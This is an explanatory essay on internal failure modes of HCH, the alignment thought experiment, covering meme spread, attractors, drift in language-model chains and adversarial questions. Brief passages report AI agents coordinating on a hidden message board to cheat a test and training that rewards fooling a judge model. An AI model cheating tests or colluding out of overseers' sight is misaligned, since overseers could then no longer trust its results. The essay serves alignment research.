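# Failure modes inside an ideal HCH tree

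## What HCH is and what counts as an internal failure

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment in AI safety research. A person has a limited time to answer a question and may put smaller questions to perfect copies of themselves. Each copy may consult further copies in the same way, forming a tree, and answers pass back up until the first person has enough to reply. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, introduced the idea under this name in 2016. He offered it as a precise substitute for the vague notion of "a human's enlightened judgment", which is roughly what someone would conclude after thinking a question through far more thoroughly than one person can. Researchers have since mostly used HCH to specify the answers that a trained question-answering system should aim to give. They disagree about whether it is a safe target, because a tree of only careful,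 well-meaning people might still return wrong, manipulative or harmful answers.

### The definition and an example

Christiano's original description, which the essay *Epistemology of HCH* quotes, involves a person called Hugh and a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh could use the machine. Write H for the person, and H(q, f) for the answer that H returns to question q with access to some answerer f. The description then becomes one equation, which must hold for every question q:

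HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

Repeatedly replacing the HCH on the right with its own definition produces a tree. The root is the top node, which takes the outside question and returns the final answer. Every other node is a copy of H working on one question. A subtree is a node together with all the copies below it. The branching factor is the number of copies each node consults, and the depth is the number of levels. The copies all start from the same state, share no memory, and exchange only the text of questions and answers.

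Suppose H is a biologist who gets one hour per question and can search an archive of published studies and county records. The tree has three levels, and the figures are invented.

| Node | Reads | Asks | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Why did twice as many honeybee colonies as usual die in the county last winter? | A and B | Mites are the likeliest cause; the weather was ordinary. Moderate confidence, because a third of hives have no inspection record. |
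| A | Did the county's hives carry enough parasitic mites last autumn to make winter collapse likely? | A1 and A2 | Probably yes: 5 mites per 100 bees, against a danger level of 3. A third of hives have no record. |
| B | Was last winter harsh enough to double colony deaths by itself? | B1 | No. The number of days too cold for flying was close to average. |
| A1 | What autumn mite count do published studies link with winter collapse? | Nothing | About 3 per 100 bees. |
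| A2 | What was the median mite count in the county's October inspections? | Nothing | 5 per 100 bees. A third of hives have no record. |
| B1 | On how many days last winter was it too cold for bees to fly, and what is the ten-year average? | Nothing | 41 days; the average is 38. |

Node A2 never learns that any colonies died. The root sees no inspection records, only the two sentences A chose to write. If A had left out the missing third of the hives, nothing the root saw during its hour would have revealed the omission.

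The root's clock stops while the copies work. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that has tried out trees of this kind with real people, explains that if consultations took real time, the whole tree would have only as long as the root has. With real workers, every remedy has a drawback. Pausing the clock gives a worker extra time to think, and handing the half-finished task to a fresh worker loses whatever the first one had in mind but did not write down. The thought experiment avoids these problems by stipulating that answers arrive at once.

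### Why the tree needs a limit

The equation doesn't require the questions to get smaller. If H forwards every question unchanged and repeats whatever answer comes back, then H(q, f) = f(q). The equation reduces to HCH(q) = HCH(q), which any answer function satisfies, including one that replies "seven" to everything. In the corresponding tree, each copy of H passes the question to another copy, without end, and none of them does any work on it.

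The equation can also lack an ordinary solution. If H passes each yes-or-no question to a copy and returns the opposite answer, no fixed answer is consistent. If answers may be random, the probability p of "yes" must satisfy p = 1 − p, so p is one half. The researcher Abram Demski has modelled HCH as a probabilistic machine of this kind. *Epistemology of HCH* explains that such a machine is designed to handle questions about itself.

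Replacing these two silly people with a sensible H does not remove the problem. Suppose a message is so persuasive that H always repeats it after receiving it from a copy. If H consults at least one copy on every question, then a function that replies to everything with that message satisfies the equation. A function that gives careful and correct answers might satisfy it too, and knowing exactly who H is would not tell us which of the two functions "HCH" refers to.

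A depth limit settles it. Let HCH₀(q) be what H answers with no help, and for each n above zero let

HCHₙ(q) = H(q, HCHₙ₋₁).

Each line determines the next, so a given H has exactly one HCHₙ (or one distribution over answers, if H is sometimes random). The bee example is HCH₂. The relay now returns whatever the bottom copy answers unaided. The contrarian's answer flips each time the tree gains a level, so deeper trees need not converge. Ought prefers to limit the total number of calls to H instead of the depth. The whole tree gets a budget of n calls, each node decides what share of its remaining budget a sub-question may use, and unused calls are returned with the answer. In unlimited HCH, n has no bound.

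Finite trees can be enormous. With ten questions per node and ten levels, there are about 1.1 billion nodes. At a day each, that is about three million years of work, too much for anyone to check by reading. A limit also makes the answer unique but not necessarily good, because the persuasive message can still take over a finite tree if a single copy writes it.

### Stronger trees, and who H is

In the basic tree, now often called "weak HCH", a node has to read everything it works on, and its exchange with a copy ends at the first answer. Ought points out that such a tree can't sort a list of a million entries, because no node could take in the list. In Christiano's "Strong HCH" (2016), a node can hand over a reference, a label that stands for material the node has not read, and the receiving copy can open the label or pass it along. A node can also send follow-up messages to a copy it has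 already consulted, or give another node a reference to that copy. Ought treats each state of a consulted copy as a snapshot, so that H can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different question.

Once nodes can pass references, the tree can in principle carry out any computation. Ought describes one way to do this, in which each copy performs a single step of a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) and sees only the current spot on the machine's tape. This extra power matters for safety as well as capability, because nobody in such a tree needs to know what the program does.

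H does not have to be one person. The equation only requires a fixed process that takes a question and a helper and returns an answer, so H can be a team of researchers with software, internal review and a rulebook. An earlier version of Christiano's idea already gave the person access to programming, experiments and conversation. Teams catch mistakes that a lone worker misses, but every node is then the same team, so any blind spot its members share is present at every node.

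### Why anyone would aim at it

HCH matters outside philosophy because of a training method called iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the method, which starts with a human H and an untrained model X. H answers each question by splitting it into parts and asking several copies of X to answer them, and X learns to predict the combined system's answers. At first X's answers are noise, so X learns to answer only the simple questions that H can answer alone. H can then use X to answer slightly harder questions, X learns to answer those too, and the cycle repeats. If all goes well, X eventually approximates a very large team of copies of H, although it need not reason the way the team would.

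Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examines imitative amplification, in which the model purely imitates the human-plus-model system. A perfect imitator would give the answers a human would give while consulting it, which is the HCH equation again. Reaching this ideal exactly would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. The ideal still matters because it determines outer alignment, Hubinger's term for whether people would be happy with a model that actually pursued the objective they trained it on. Inner alignment is whether training produces such a model. For imitative amplification, outer alignment comes down to whether HCH is aligned, and Hubinger expects this to depend heavily on which humans are in the tree and what policy they follow.

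The problem of multiple solutions also arises in training. A model that answered every question with the self-repeating message would also match the human consulting it, and so would score perfectly on imitation. Training that builds up from questions H can answer alone seems unlikely to produce such a model, but the imitation objective by itself does not rule it out.

### Internal failures and approximation errors

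Any trained system will differ from exact HCH somewhere, and each such difference is an approximation error. The model may misread an unusual question that H would have understood, or it may have learned to imitate H during training while pursuing some other aim. An internal failure is a bad answer that exact HCH would also give. Replacing every model in the system with a real copy of H would therefore remove the approximation errors but leave the internal failures. If node A dropped the caveat about the missing third of the hives because the model imitated H poorly, the replacement would restore it. If H tends to drop such caveats an hour into a tedious question, the answer would stay as misleading as before, and better training would not help.

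Some internal failures are plain human error. If each node has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious slip, a tree of 1,111 nodes (four levels, with each node above the bottom asking ten questions) has about a two-in-three chance of containing at least one. Whether a slip reaches the root depends on how sceptically the copies above it read the answers they receive. Ought also worries about failures without any slip, where every copy acts sensibly on the little it sees but the tree as a whole still goes wrong because no copy sees the whole problem.

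Other cases are failures only by some standards. Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, considered a related scheme in which AI systems debate before a human judge. He argued that a judge who cares about the world would favour urgent and valuable information over an answer to the question posed. *Epistemology of HCH* applies this argument to HCH, where an altruistic H who is asked something trivial might answer a more important question instead. This would be a failure to someone who wanted a reliable question-answerer, but not by H's own values. The problem counts as internal because exact copies of H would do the same thing.

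The case for trusting HCH starts with its parts, each of which is a person of known character with a manageable question and no wish to hurt anybody. As Hubinger describes the hope, the designers control what the humans do, so they should be able to ensure that all the optimisation (the pressure pushing answers towards some outcome) comes from those humans. If H is benevolent and trusts helpers who are also H, good intentions ought to carry from the bottom of the tree to the top.

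*Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, grants that groups of aligned agents often behave in ways that look unaligned, and calls it an open question how to preserve alignment as such groups grow more capable. The proposed routes to failure are these:

- An idea that H tends to repeat can spread from copy to copy because it is catchy or alarming, whether or not it is true.
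- A question, or an argument inside one, can mislead the copy that reads it or turn that copy against the task. Caps on how much a node may read at once are meant to block this, at some cost in ability.
- A search that the tree runs for a good reason can turn up a plan or program with aims of its own.
- Judgement that is sound for an hour may drift when the tree strings together the equivalent of thousands of years of thought.
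- Copies can lose track of what a subtask was for, or distort instructions a little at each level of delegation.

Much of the concern about the search route comes from a challenge that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, put to Christiano in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*. Yudkowsky imagines copies that each run for at most one day in total, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can get as far as algebra by evening. He asks how they could invent an advanced technique for training neural networks without merely operating, step by step, a Turing machine that runs a general AI. If they could not, the tree's most impressive answers would come from that AI, and the good character of the people operating the machine would guarantee very little.

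Exact HCH cannot be built, because it requires perfect copies of a person who reply instantly. The evidence therefore consists of arguments and experiments on imperfect approximations. Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and their models learned almost as efficiently as models trained on the correct answers. But they used a hand-written algorithm in place of H, and such an algorithm cannot get tired or be swayed by flattery or persuasion. Ought's experiments came closer to HCH by using people. In one, participants evaluated claims about film reviews while seeing only a single step of the argument. However, *Epistemology of HCH* observes that this work studies how much such a tree can do and assumes that its answers would be aligned.

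## Ideas that spread from copy to copy

An answer from deep in an HCH tree reaches the root only if every copy in between decides to pass it on. In the honeybee example, the root learned about the uninspected hives because node A thought the gap was worth repeating. A large tree involves billions of these decisions, and in each one a copy of H repeats whatever seems important and convincing, which can include false messages.

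A meme is an idea, phrase or argument that H tends to pass on after reading it. There are two arguments that memes could take over a tree of careful people, one based on competition between messages and the other on the repeated effect of one reader's habits. In both, this could happen even if no copy means harm and no outsider sends in a deliberately harmful question.

### Selection among messages

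John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the argument from competition in 2022, as part of a wider case against solving problems by dividing them among copies. Far down the tree, some copy ignores its question and instead reports that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. Very few copies do this, but a big enough tree contains many that do, and their arguments vary. The copy one level up reads the message with its other answers and chooses what to include in its own reply. It drops weak messages and passes on those that a conscientious reader feels obliged to repeat, which then compete with messages passed up from other subtrees.

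A message reaches the top of a deep tree only if dozens of copies of H in turn read it and repeat it. Truth helps a message only as far as H can recognise it in the time available. This selection happens even if every copy means well, because it doesn't depend on what anyone intends.

Selection also affects ordinary answers. Suppose one copy writes that mites killed the bees, and another writes that mites probably killed them unless the uninspected hives were unusual. The blunt answer is shorter and easier to build on. If H even slightly prefers to quote blunt answers, caveats become rarer as answers move up the tree, even though no copy decided to hide one. Wentworth expects people to play down contrary evidence by reflex, even among colleagues who share a goal, and answers that omit this evidence are more likely to be passed up the tree.

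A rough calculation can show how strong the selection could be if each message has a score for how readily H passes it on and the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Someone who reads a million messages in a lifetime can expect the highest-scoring one to lie a little under 5 standard deviations above the average. If each node writes one message, the highest-scoring message in a tree of 1.1 billion nodes lies about 6 standard deviations above the average. A tree a hundred levels deep, in which every node asks two copies, has about 2¹⁰⁰ (10³⁰) nodes. Its highest-scoring message lies about 12 standard deviations above the average, and H has no experience of anything like it.

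The calculation probably overstates the danger. No copy compares all 2¹⁰⁰ messages, since each one picks from the few in front of it, and a person writing for an hour may be unable to produce anything 12 standard deviations above the mean. Also, if H is a decent judge, the messages H finds convincing are more likely than average to be true, so selection favors truth as well as catchiness. But H learned which arguments to trust by reading ordinary ones, and that experience may not help H judge the most compelling argument in 10³⁰.

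### A model of the spread

A simple model shows when a meme dies out and when it takes over. It is only illustrative, with invented numbers. It follows a single meme up the tree, using four quantities:

- q(k) is the chance that a node with k levels of copies below it returns the meme.
- e is the chance that a node starts the meme by itself.
- s is the chance that a node passes the meme on after reading it in one particular answer.
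- b is the branching factor.

A bottom node can only start the meme, so q(0) = e. A higher node leaves the meme out only if it doesn't start it and doesn't pick it up from any of its b answers. If those events are independent, then

q(k+1) = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − s·q(k))ᵇ.

While q is small, the right-hand side is close to e + bs·q(k), so each level multiplies the meme's chances by about bs. If bs is below one, the meme becomes less likely to survive as it moves up the tree, and q settles near e/(1 − bs). If bs is above one, q grows at every level until most subtrees return the meme. Epidemiologists use the same kind of threshold to tell whether an infection will spread.

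When b = 10 and s = 0.05, bs is 0.5 and q stays near 2e. When s rises to 0.2, bs is 2, so q roughly doubles at each level and then flattens out at about 0.84 for any nonzero e, however small. The table uses an e of one in a million.

| Levels of copies below the node | Chance of returning the meme, s = 0.05 | Chance of returning the meme, s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
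| 9 | 2 in a million | 0.1% |
| 14 | 2 in a million | 3% |
| 19 | 2 in a million | 52% |
| 24 | 2 in a million | 84% |

The row with nine levels below the node is the tree of 1.1 billion copies. About 1,100 of them start the meme, but even with s = 0.2 the root returns it only once in a thousand runs. Ten more levels raise the chance to about 50%. Making H less prone to start the meme, by cutting e by a further factor of a million, only delays the takeover by about twenty levels. Preventing it requires a lower s, fewer questions per node or a shallower tree.

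H can lower s by checking alarming claims. Suppose H removes the urgent language from such a claim and asks a fresh copy to look for errors. If this catches three out of four false alarms, s falls from 0.2 to 0.05, which puts the meme back below the threshold.

Comparing answers can work even better. Suppose H puts each of its ten questions to three separate copies and considers a claim only if at least two of them return it. The chance of this is 3q² − 2q³, which replaces q(k) in the formula. When one subtree in a million returns the meme, at least two of the three copies return it only three times in a trillion, so the effective value of s drops from 0.2 to less than one in a million. The meme can now spread only if more than about one copy in five already returns it. A true warning should still get through, because all three copies can find the evidence for it.

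With voting, a ten-level tree would need about 20,000 times as many bottom nodes. Voting protects only against accidental errors. If something in the question leads H to the same mistaken alarm one time in four, then e is 0.25, the copies often confirm each other's mistake, and q passes 0.9 within four levels despite the vote.

### Attractors

The argument from habit does not depend on a rare event. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, treats H as a map from messages to messages. H reads one message and writes another, the next copy reads that and writes a third, and so on. An attractor is a set of messages, small compared with all possible messages, that H tends to answer with others from the same set. Its basin is the wider set of messages that lead into the attractor as copies keep reading and responding. Steiner's example is very sad text. If reading it makes H write more of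 it, one gloomy question can make a whole branch gloomy.

The attractor picture fits questions better than answers. The first question a copy asks depends only on the question it was given, because no answers have come back yet. Every finite tree needs one attractor among questions, in which copies stop asking and simply answer. Answers fit less well because a copy reads each one alongside its own question and other answers, and no small set of messages could survive every possible combination. H can still have a strong tendency to reproduce a pattern, but the resulting attractor lasts only a limited number of levels. If each copy reproduces the pattern 90% of the time, the pattern has about a 35% chance of lasting ten levels and about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty. If each copy reproduces it 99% of the time, the chance of lasting fifty levels is 61%.

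A long-lived attractor has to be self-repairing. A framing of a problem can be, because a copy that receives it slightly garbled fills in the gaps from habit and sends on a cleaner version. A precise pattern of flashing lights that compelled every viewer to reproduce it would be much more fragile, because one misplaced flash would end the compulsion and nothing in the viewer's mind would correct the error. The patterns that last should therefore look like exaggerated forms of ordinary human nature. Besides framings and moods, Steiner suggests arguments that everyone should be working on something else, apparent solutions to the entire problem, jokes too good to keep to oneself, and seductive conspiracy theories.

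The bee tree contains a mild case. Its root asked only about mites and the weather. If the bees had died of pesticide poisoning, a copy who found an odd pesticide reading would probably have left it out as off topic, and the answer would have been wrong even though each copy behaved reasonably.

Many attractors are harmless. A polite tone or a fixed layout for answers can run through an entire tree without changing a conclusion. Other attractors help. A copy that receives careful answers with stated levels of confidence will probably write one too, and a designer could try to strengthen that habit. But Steiner sees no reason to expect a single attractor that contains good reasoning about every subject. A pattern lasts because of how H's mind works, and only part of that has to do with getting the answer right.

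Depth matters because each level is another pass through the same mind. If H pulls messages only slightly towards a favourite framing, a tree of three levels mostly returns the answer the evidence supports, but a tree of a hundred levels may return the favourite framing. If human readers have a few large attractors like this, their deep trees should be fairly predictable, but if they have trillions of tiny ones, knowing that attractors exist gives almost no help in predicting what a tree will return.

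### Chains of people

Psychologists have for decades studied chains in which each person learns from the one before. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses an idealised chain. Each learner hears some sentences, infers which language they came from, and then speaks that language to the next learner. The learners use Bayes' rule to combine what they hear with a prior, which is how probable each language seemed before they heard anything. If they pick a language at random in proportion to its resulting probability, then after enough links the chance that a learner speaks a given language equals its prior probability. Neither the starting language nor the number of sentences each learner hears changes this result.

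If one learner's language is a random draw from the prior, the sentences that learner speaks match, on average, what the next learner expected to hear, so the next learner's language is also a random draw from the prior. A chain that starts anywhere else drifts towards the prior.

The case of two languages shows how fast this can happen, and it also applies to caveats. Suppose copies drop a caveat 3% of the time when they read an answer that has it, and add it 1% of the time when they read an answer that lacks it. After many levels, a quarter of answers carry the caveat, whatever the bottom copies wrote. The influence of the bottom copies shrinks by 4% per level, so half of it is gone after 17 levels.

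Griffiths and Kalish also found conditions under which the starting point keeps its influence. Some chains contain sinks, which are languages that every later learner keeps once anyone has adopted them. A chain with several sinks gets stuck in one of them, and its starting point affects which one. A message that H always repeats after reading it would be a sink in an HCH tree. If learners always choose the most probable language, as a careful person might, instead of drawing one at random, the outcome depends on how much information passes between learners as well as on the prior.

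Real people behave much like the idealised learners. In one laboratory experiment, 288 students in 32 chains of nine learned how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. Each student's test answers became the training examples for the next student in the chain. Some chains began with a rising straight line, and others with a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random pairs. Twenty-eight chains settled on the rising line, three settled on the falling line, and one never settled.

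*Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (2025) traces such findings back to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had chains of people reproduce stories and pictures from memory. Details dropped out, a few features became exaggerated, and the rest moved towards what people already expected. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which adults learned an invented language from one another. The language varied unpredictably at first, but the variation eventually disappeared, even though each adult had only a slight bias towards regularity. Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, argue that biases in learning and memory can also limit what people build on earlier discoveries.

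These chains differ from HCH in ways that should make a tree more reliable. The students with the bars had no further evidence to consult, and they didn't know that anyone would learn from their answers. A copy of H knows how the tree works, can ask for a second opinion, and usually has a question that rules out most irrelevant replies. It also reads several answers instead of one. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) revisits the convergence result for populations of learners, which is closer to that situation. But reading several answers doesn't always help. In the voting version of the spread model, comparing answers made rare memes rarer but common ones more common. The human experiments are good evidence that small shared leanings add up over many links, but much weaker evidence about how quickly this would happen among people trying to prevent it.

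### Chains of language models

Language models allow much longer chains. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) gave six models 20 texts written by people, including news articles, scientific abstracts and social media comments. The task was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Each output became the next input, for 50 steps. They ran five chains for every combination of model, task and text, and scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

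An attractor's strength is measured by how far the score of the starting text predicts the score of the final one. The strength is 1 if the starting score predicts nothing and 0 if it carries through completely. Every combination of model, task and score had an attractor by this measure, and looser tasks had stronger ones. Strength was 0.22 to 0.42 higher for continuing a text than for rephrasing it (95% credible interval). One starting text was an insulting comment from a quarrel about military service in Vietnam. After 50 steps of continuing it, GPT-3.5 was writing a loving tribute to a dead friend, whereas after 50 steps of rephrasing it was still describing the quarrel, but more politely.

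The result of a single step often didn't predict the result of a whole chain. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B wrote less toxic text than Llama-3-8B at first, but after nine steps Llama-3-8B's text was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's. Testing H on one question at a time could likewise miss a tendency that appears only over many steps.

The effect of the task is mildly encouraging for HCH. A node that has to report the median mite count is doing something more like rephrasing than continuing, so narrow questions should slow the drift. A node that has to suggest what else the root should consider could drift much further. The models also had fewer safeguards against drift than a person would have. Most were small even for 2024, and none could compare its text with the original or had any reason to try.

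Copies of one model in open conversation can drift far from where they started. The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on tests of the model by the AI company Anthropic, describes an example. Anthropic connected pairs of copies and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. It analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. Nearly all turned quickly to the nature of consciousness, and the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. The copies then thanked each other lavishly, and by turn 30 most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or empty messages that stood for silence. Anthropic had not deliberately trained the model to do this.

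The effect was weaker in tests that gave the model a specific task or role, but about 13% of those interactions still reached the same state within 50 turns. When the copies in the free conversations could stop at any time, they stopped after about seven turns, usually before anything spiritual happened. A copy of H also has a task and stops when it has finished, but its answer goes to another copy of H, so a pattern can continue up the tree after the conversation that produced it has ended. However, a copy of H sees only a question and a few answers, while the two Claudes could see everything they had said to each other, so it should be harder for a mood to build up in the tree.

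One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to its partner's warmth with slightly more warmth. Ko and Geiping (2026) mention this idea in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, where they tested a wider range of models in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When copies of one model debated each other, they ended up with a manner typical of that model. For example, Claude Haiku kept commenting on the conversation itself. The pattern held when the researchers removed the assigned sides and when they repeated a selection of the debates. But the copies did not reliably drive each other to extremes. Without assigned sides, each model settled at its own characteristic level of support for the topics and stayed there.

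Goals, as well as manners, can spread between agents. In August 2026, Greenblatt reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 AI agents in separate sandboxes had shared an unsanctioned message board, where agents coordinated for days on ways to cheat a test.

### Why identical copies are more exposed

In an ordinary organisation, an idea that persuades one person soon reaches someone who rejects it. In exact HCH everyone is a copy of H, so a flawed argument that persuades one copy will tend to persuade the others, and s in the spread model describes a single person's weakness instead of an average over many people. The model also assumes that copies err independently, which is too optimistic. Two copies with similar questions share the same memories, training and sensitivities, so their agreement may add very little evidence.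 A root that hears the same surprising claim from four branches might feel sure of it, though it has learned only that H finds the claim surprising and believable.

Some people reply that the problem isn't special to HCH. Human research also consists of people reading messages and writing new ones over a long time, so if careful people always end up in strange attractors, researchers will too. This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the tree is hopeless but ordinary research is fine, though the comparison isn't exact. A researcher remembers yesterday's work, including half-formed doubts that were never written down, while a copy of H gets only what another copy chose to write. Researchers also differ from each other, and they keep running into results they didn't expect.

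### Forewarned copies, mixed teams and experiments

The easiest defence is to tell H about the problem. H's rulebook could include instructions to be extra suspicious of urgent messages for the root, to restate claims in neutral language before passing them on, and to treat agreement between copies as weak evidence. Wentworth thinks copies of himself would watch for this kind of selection and might avoid it. But he is wary of his own optimism. Most people probably believe an organisation made of copies of themselves would work better than the organisations they know, and he expects most of them to be wrong.

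Forewarning should help a lot against the memes that H can foresee, but the spread model shows why it may not be enough. Suppose the rulebook stops every kind of alarm except one kind in a million, which H still passes on with s = 0.2. The tree is much safer at moderate depths, but the surviving kind can still take over about twenty levels further up. A meme can also get through by seeming calm, well sourced and properly checked, because H trusts such messages under the rulebook. So the rules have to hold s below 1/b for every message that copies are likely to write, or the tree has to be shallow. Strict rules will also stop some urgent messages that are true.

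Using different people addresses the monoculture directly. Suppose one person passes on a meme with probability 0.3, another passes it on with probability 0.02, and each node asks ten questions. If the two fill the nodes at random, s averages 0.16, so bs is 1.6 and the meme still spreads. If they take alternate levels, the expected number of copies triples at one level and falls to a fifth at the next, so the meme dies out. A meme could then spread only by appealing to both people. Alternatively, H could be a team of the two that repeats only what both endorse. If they judge independently, s falls to 0.006.

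Even with different people in the tree, independent judgement is difficult to maintain. When Ko and Geiping had two different models debate each other, the models ended 24% closer together on average than the same two did when each debated its own copy. Claude Haiku changed least and influenced its partners most, and they began commenting on the conversation as it did. Perez and colleagues alternated two models in one chain and found that its attractor often lay between those of the separate models. A forceful member could have a similar effect on a human team, which would then share that person's weaknesses but have the confidence of a group. Having people write separate notes before any discussion would help, but it would take up more of each node's hour. Alternating people between levels also gives up the simple definition of HCH, since the tree no longer consists of one H consulting itself,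 and a training method would have to imitate several people and keep track of whose turn it was.

Access to experiments is probably the best protection where it's available. A chain of learners with no outside evidence drifts towards what they already believed, but if they get new observations, their conclusions also depend on the world. A copy who reads that pesticides killed the bees can ask for a chemical test of the dead ones, so a false claim has to pass the test as well as convince the reader. Wentworth is much more optimistic about a group of copies that can run experiments than about one that can't.

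Physical tests fit awkwardly into the ideal tree, because copies return their answers at once and a chemical test takes days. The designers could pause everything until the results came in, or limit the copies to computer experiments and existing records. Either way, H would still decide which tests to ask for, and people tend to avoid tests that might count against a favourite answer. A laboratory test can show what killed the bees, but many of the questions people would most like to put to HCH have no quick test, such as what a good future would look like or whether an argument about ethics is sound.

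## Questions that mislead or convert the person reading them

A meme spreads through an HCH tree because honest copies of H repeat it. Some texts could do more harm to each reader by changing the reader's goals. In 2022 David Udell, then a doctoral student in philosophy, analysed questions that make a copy rethink its goals so thoroughly that it stops answering in good faith. He called these adversarial questions, though in a wider sense the term covers any input that makes H answer badly, even if H's goals stay the same.

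The wider sense includes ordinary mistakes. Suppose a copy in the honeybee tree is asked why the county's beekeepers hid their mite counts last autumn. It has seen no evidence that they did, but it trusts the copy of H that asked, so it may spend its hour explaining a cover-up that never happened. This copy is still trying to help. A converted copy is more dangerous because it chooses its answer to serve its new aim and, being H, has a good idea of what another copy of H will believe.

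A copy can change its mind without failing. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If a copy is convinced by a strong argument that its research is harmful and reports this openly, the copies above can examine the argument for themselves. The copy fails if it instead hides its change of mind and slants its answer.

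Udell expects H to have weak points because machine learning models have them. His example is a model that learns to spot bone tumours in X-rays from a single hospital. If that hospital's images have a faint tint, the model may come to rely on it. The model then fails at a second hospital, where the tint is different, and anyone who knows about the flaw can adjust the colours to get whatever diagnosis they like. People formed their habits of judgement on the questions they have had time to ask, and a large tree would ask far more questions, many of them stranger.

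Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, suspects that people behave sensibly only within a small and poorly defined region of possible inputs. Another researcher answered that people can also reason explicitly, and that such reasoning already works well in surroundings very unlike those in which humans evolved. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. But he pointed to cults and Nazism as cases where ordinary human persuaders got past both, and he doubted that the check would withstand a more powerful search for weaknesses.

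### Ideologies, threats and strange strings

Udell describes three classes of adversarial question, of which people have certainly met one, ideological arguments. These have repeatedly led people to drop their old goals, recruit others and fight rival ideas. A copy could meet such an argument while researching the history of a political movement, or in a summary by another copy that already believes it. A copy that is persuaded might play down evidence against the cause, or recommend the cause's programme as the answer to an unrelated problem.

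Udell thinks this danger is manageable. The designers choose H, so they can pick someone who isn't easily swept up, ask them to work in a calm research frame of mind, and warn them about arguments that push on their values. Most arguments that convert people also take up a pamphlet or a book. Udell doubts that 280 characters would often be enough, though he doesn't rule it out. A reader of his paper objected that the first 280 characters only have to make the copy ask a question whose answer continues the conversion and leads to another question. Limiting the length of each message would slow this process but might not stop it.

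The second class consists of credible threats derived from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Udell imagines a copy that runs an automated theorem prover to check its formal models for unwelcome consequences. The prover returns a valid proof that unless the copy acts in a certain way, someone will simulate many instances of it up to this moment and then torture them forever. The copy looks for a mistake and can't find one. Unless it is extraordinarily brave, it acts as the proof specifies, even if that means misleading the copy that asked the question.

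Nobody has yet met a convincing argument of this kind, so such arguments must be rare among the ideas people have explored. Udell replies that one would be enough, and that careful, level-headed people might find it as compelling as anyone else. The copies in an ideal tree have an extra reason to take it seriously, because they know that somebody can copy them. However, a proof only shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. One premise must be that somebody has the means and the will to carry out the threat, and a theorem prover can't establish that. Threatening someone who predictably ignores threats is also pointless, so H could adopt a policy of ignoring them before the tree starts, though a frightened copy might not stick to it.

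Udell's last class is the most general. Most possible texts express ideas that nobody has ever considered, or no idea at all. Some of them might change a copy's goals through reading alone, without any persuasive argument, much as flashing lights can set off a seizure. Udell finds it plausible that such texts exist, because the human brain did not evolve to be provably secure.

The space of possible questions is certainly large enough to contain some that would mislead or convert a reader. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ strings of 280 characters, while people have probably heard or read fewer than 10²⁰ sentences in all of history. If one string in 10³⁰ could mislead or convert a reader, there would be about 10³⁷⁰ such strings, yet a tree that read a billion strings at random would have only about one chance in 10²¹ of meeting any of them. The danger therefore depends heavily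 on whether something is searching for them.

### Chance, search and sabotage

A copy might come across an adversarial question by chance during honest research, a process that the tree runs might produce one, or an outsider might plant one. Udell compares reading library books chosen at random with reading books that an adversary recommends. For the same number of books, the adversary's choices are much more likely to convert the reader.

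Human history gives some reassurance about inputs met by chance, but not enough for a very large tree. If careful people had worked through ten million research questions (an invented figure) and none had turned anyone against their colleagues, the true rate would probably be below three in ten million, by a standard statistical rule. A tree with 1.1 billion nodes could still contain more than 300 converted copies without contradicting that record. But they would be scattered, and most would be many levels below the root, so honest copies in between could compare their answers with others.

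Steiner, who proposed the attractor picture, thinks that comparing HCH with models that fail on adversarial inputs is somewhat misleading. He argues that such inputs are almost impossible to eliminate but matter little unless something powerful is searching for them, whereas attractors matter even without an adversary. Udell agreed, provided that the tree doesn't create its own adversary. The theorem prover in his example might become one, because it searches for proofs without excluding those that frighten people.

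Udell also reports Christiano's intuition that countermeasures people design for a purpose should use computing power more efficiently than accidental hazards do, and so should keep their advantage as the tree grows. This is a good reason to worry less about accidental hazards. It applies much less to sabotage, since an attacker also designs inputs for a purpose.

The pressure to find H's weaknesses also depends on the method used to train the system that approximates HCH. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares how much of this pressure several training methods create. Many of them use a helper model to judge a main model's work, and reward the main model for a high score. Fooling the judge raises the score, so training searches for the judge's weaknesses. Imitative amplification rewards only imitation, so the model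 gets no reward for fooling anyone. The model also has an incentive to avoid asking its copies questions that would make them fail.

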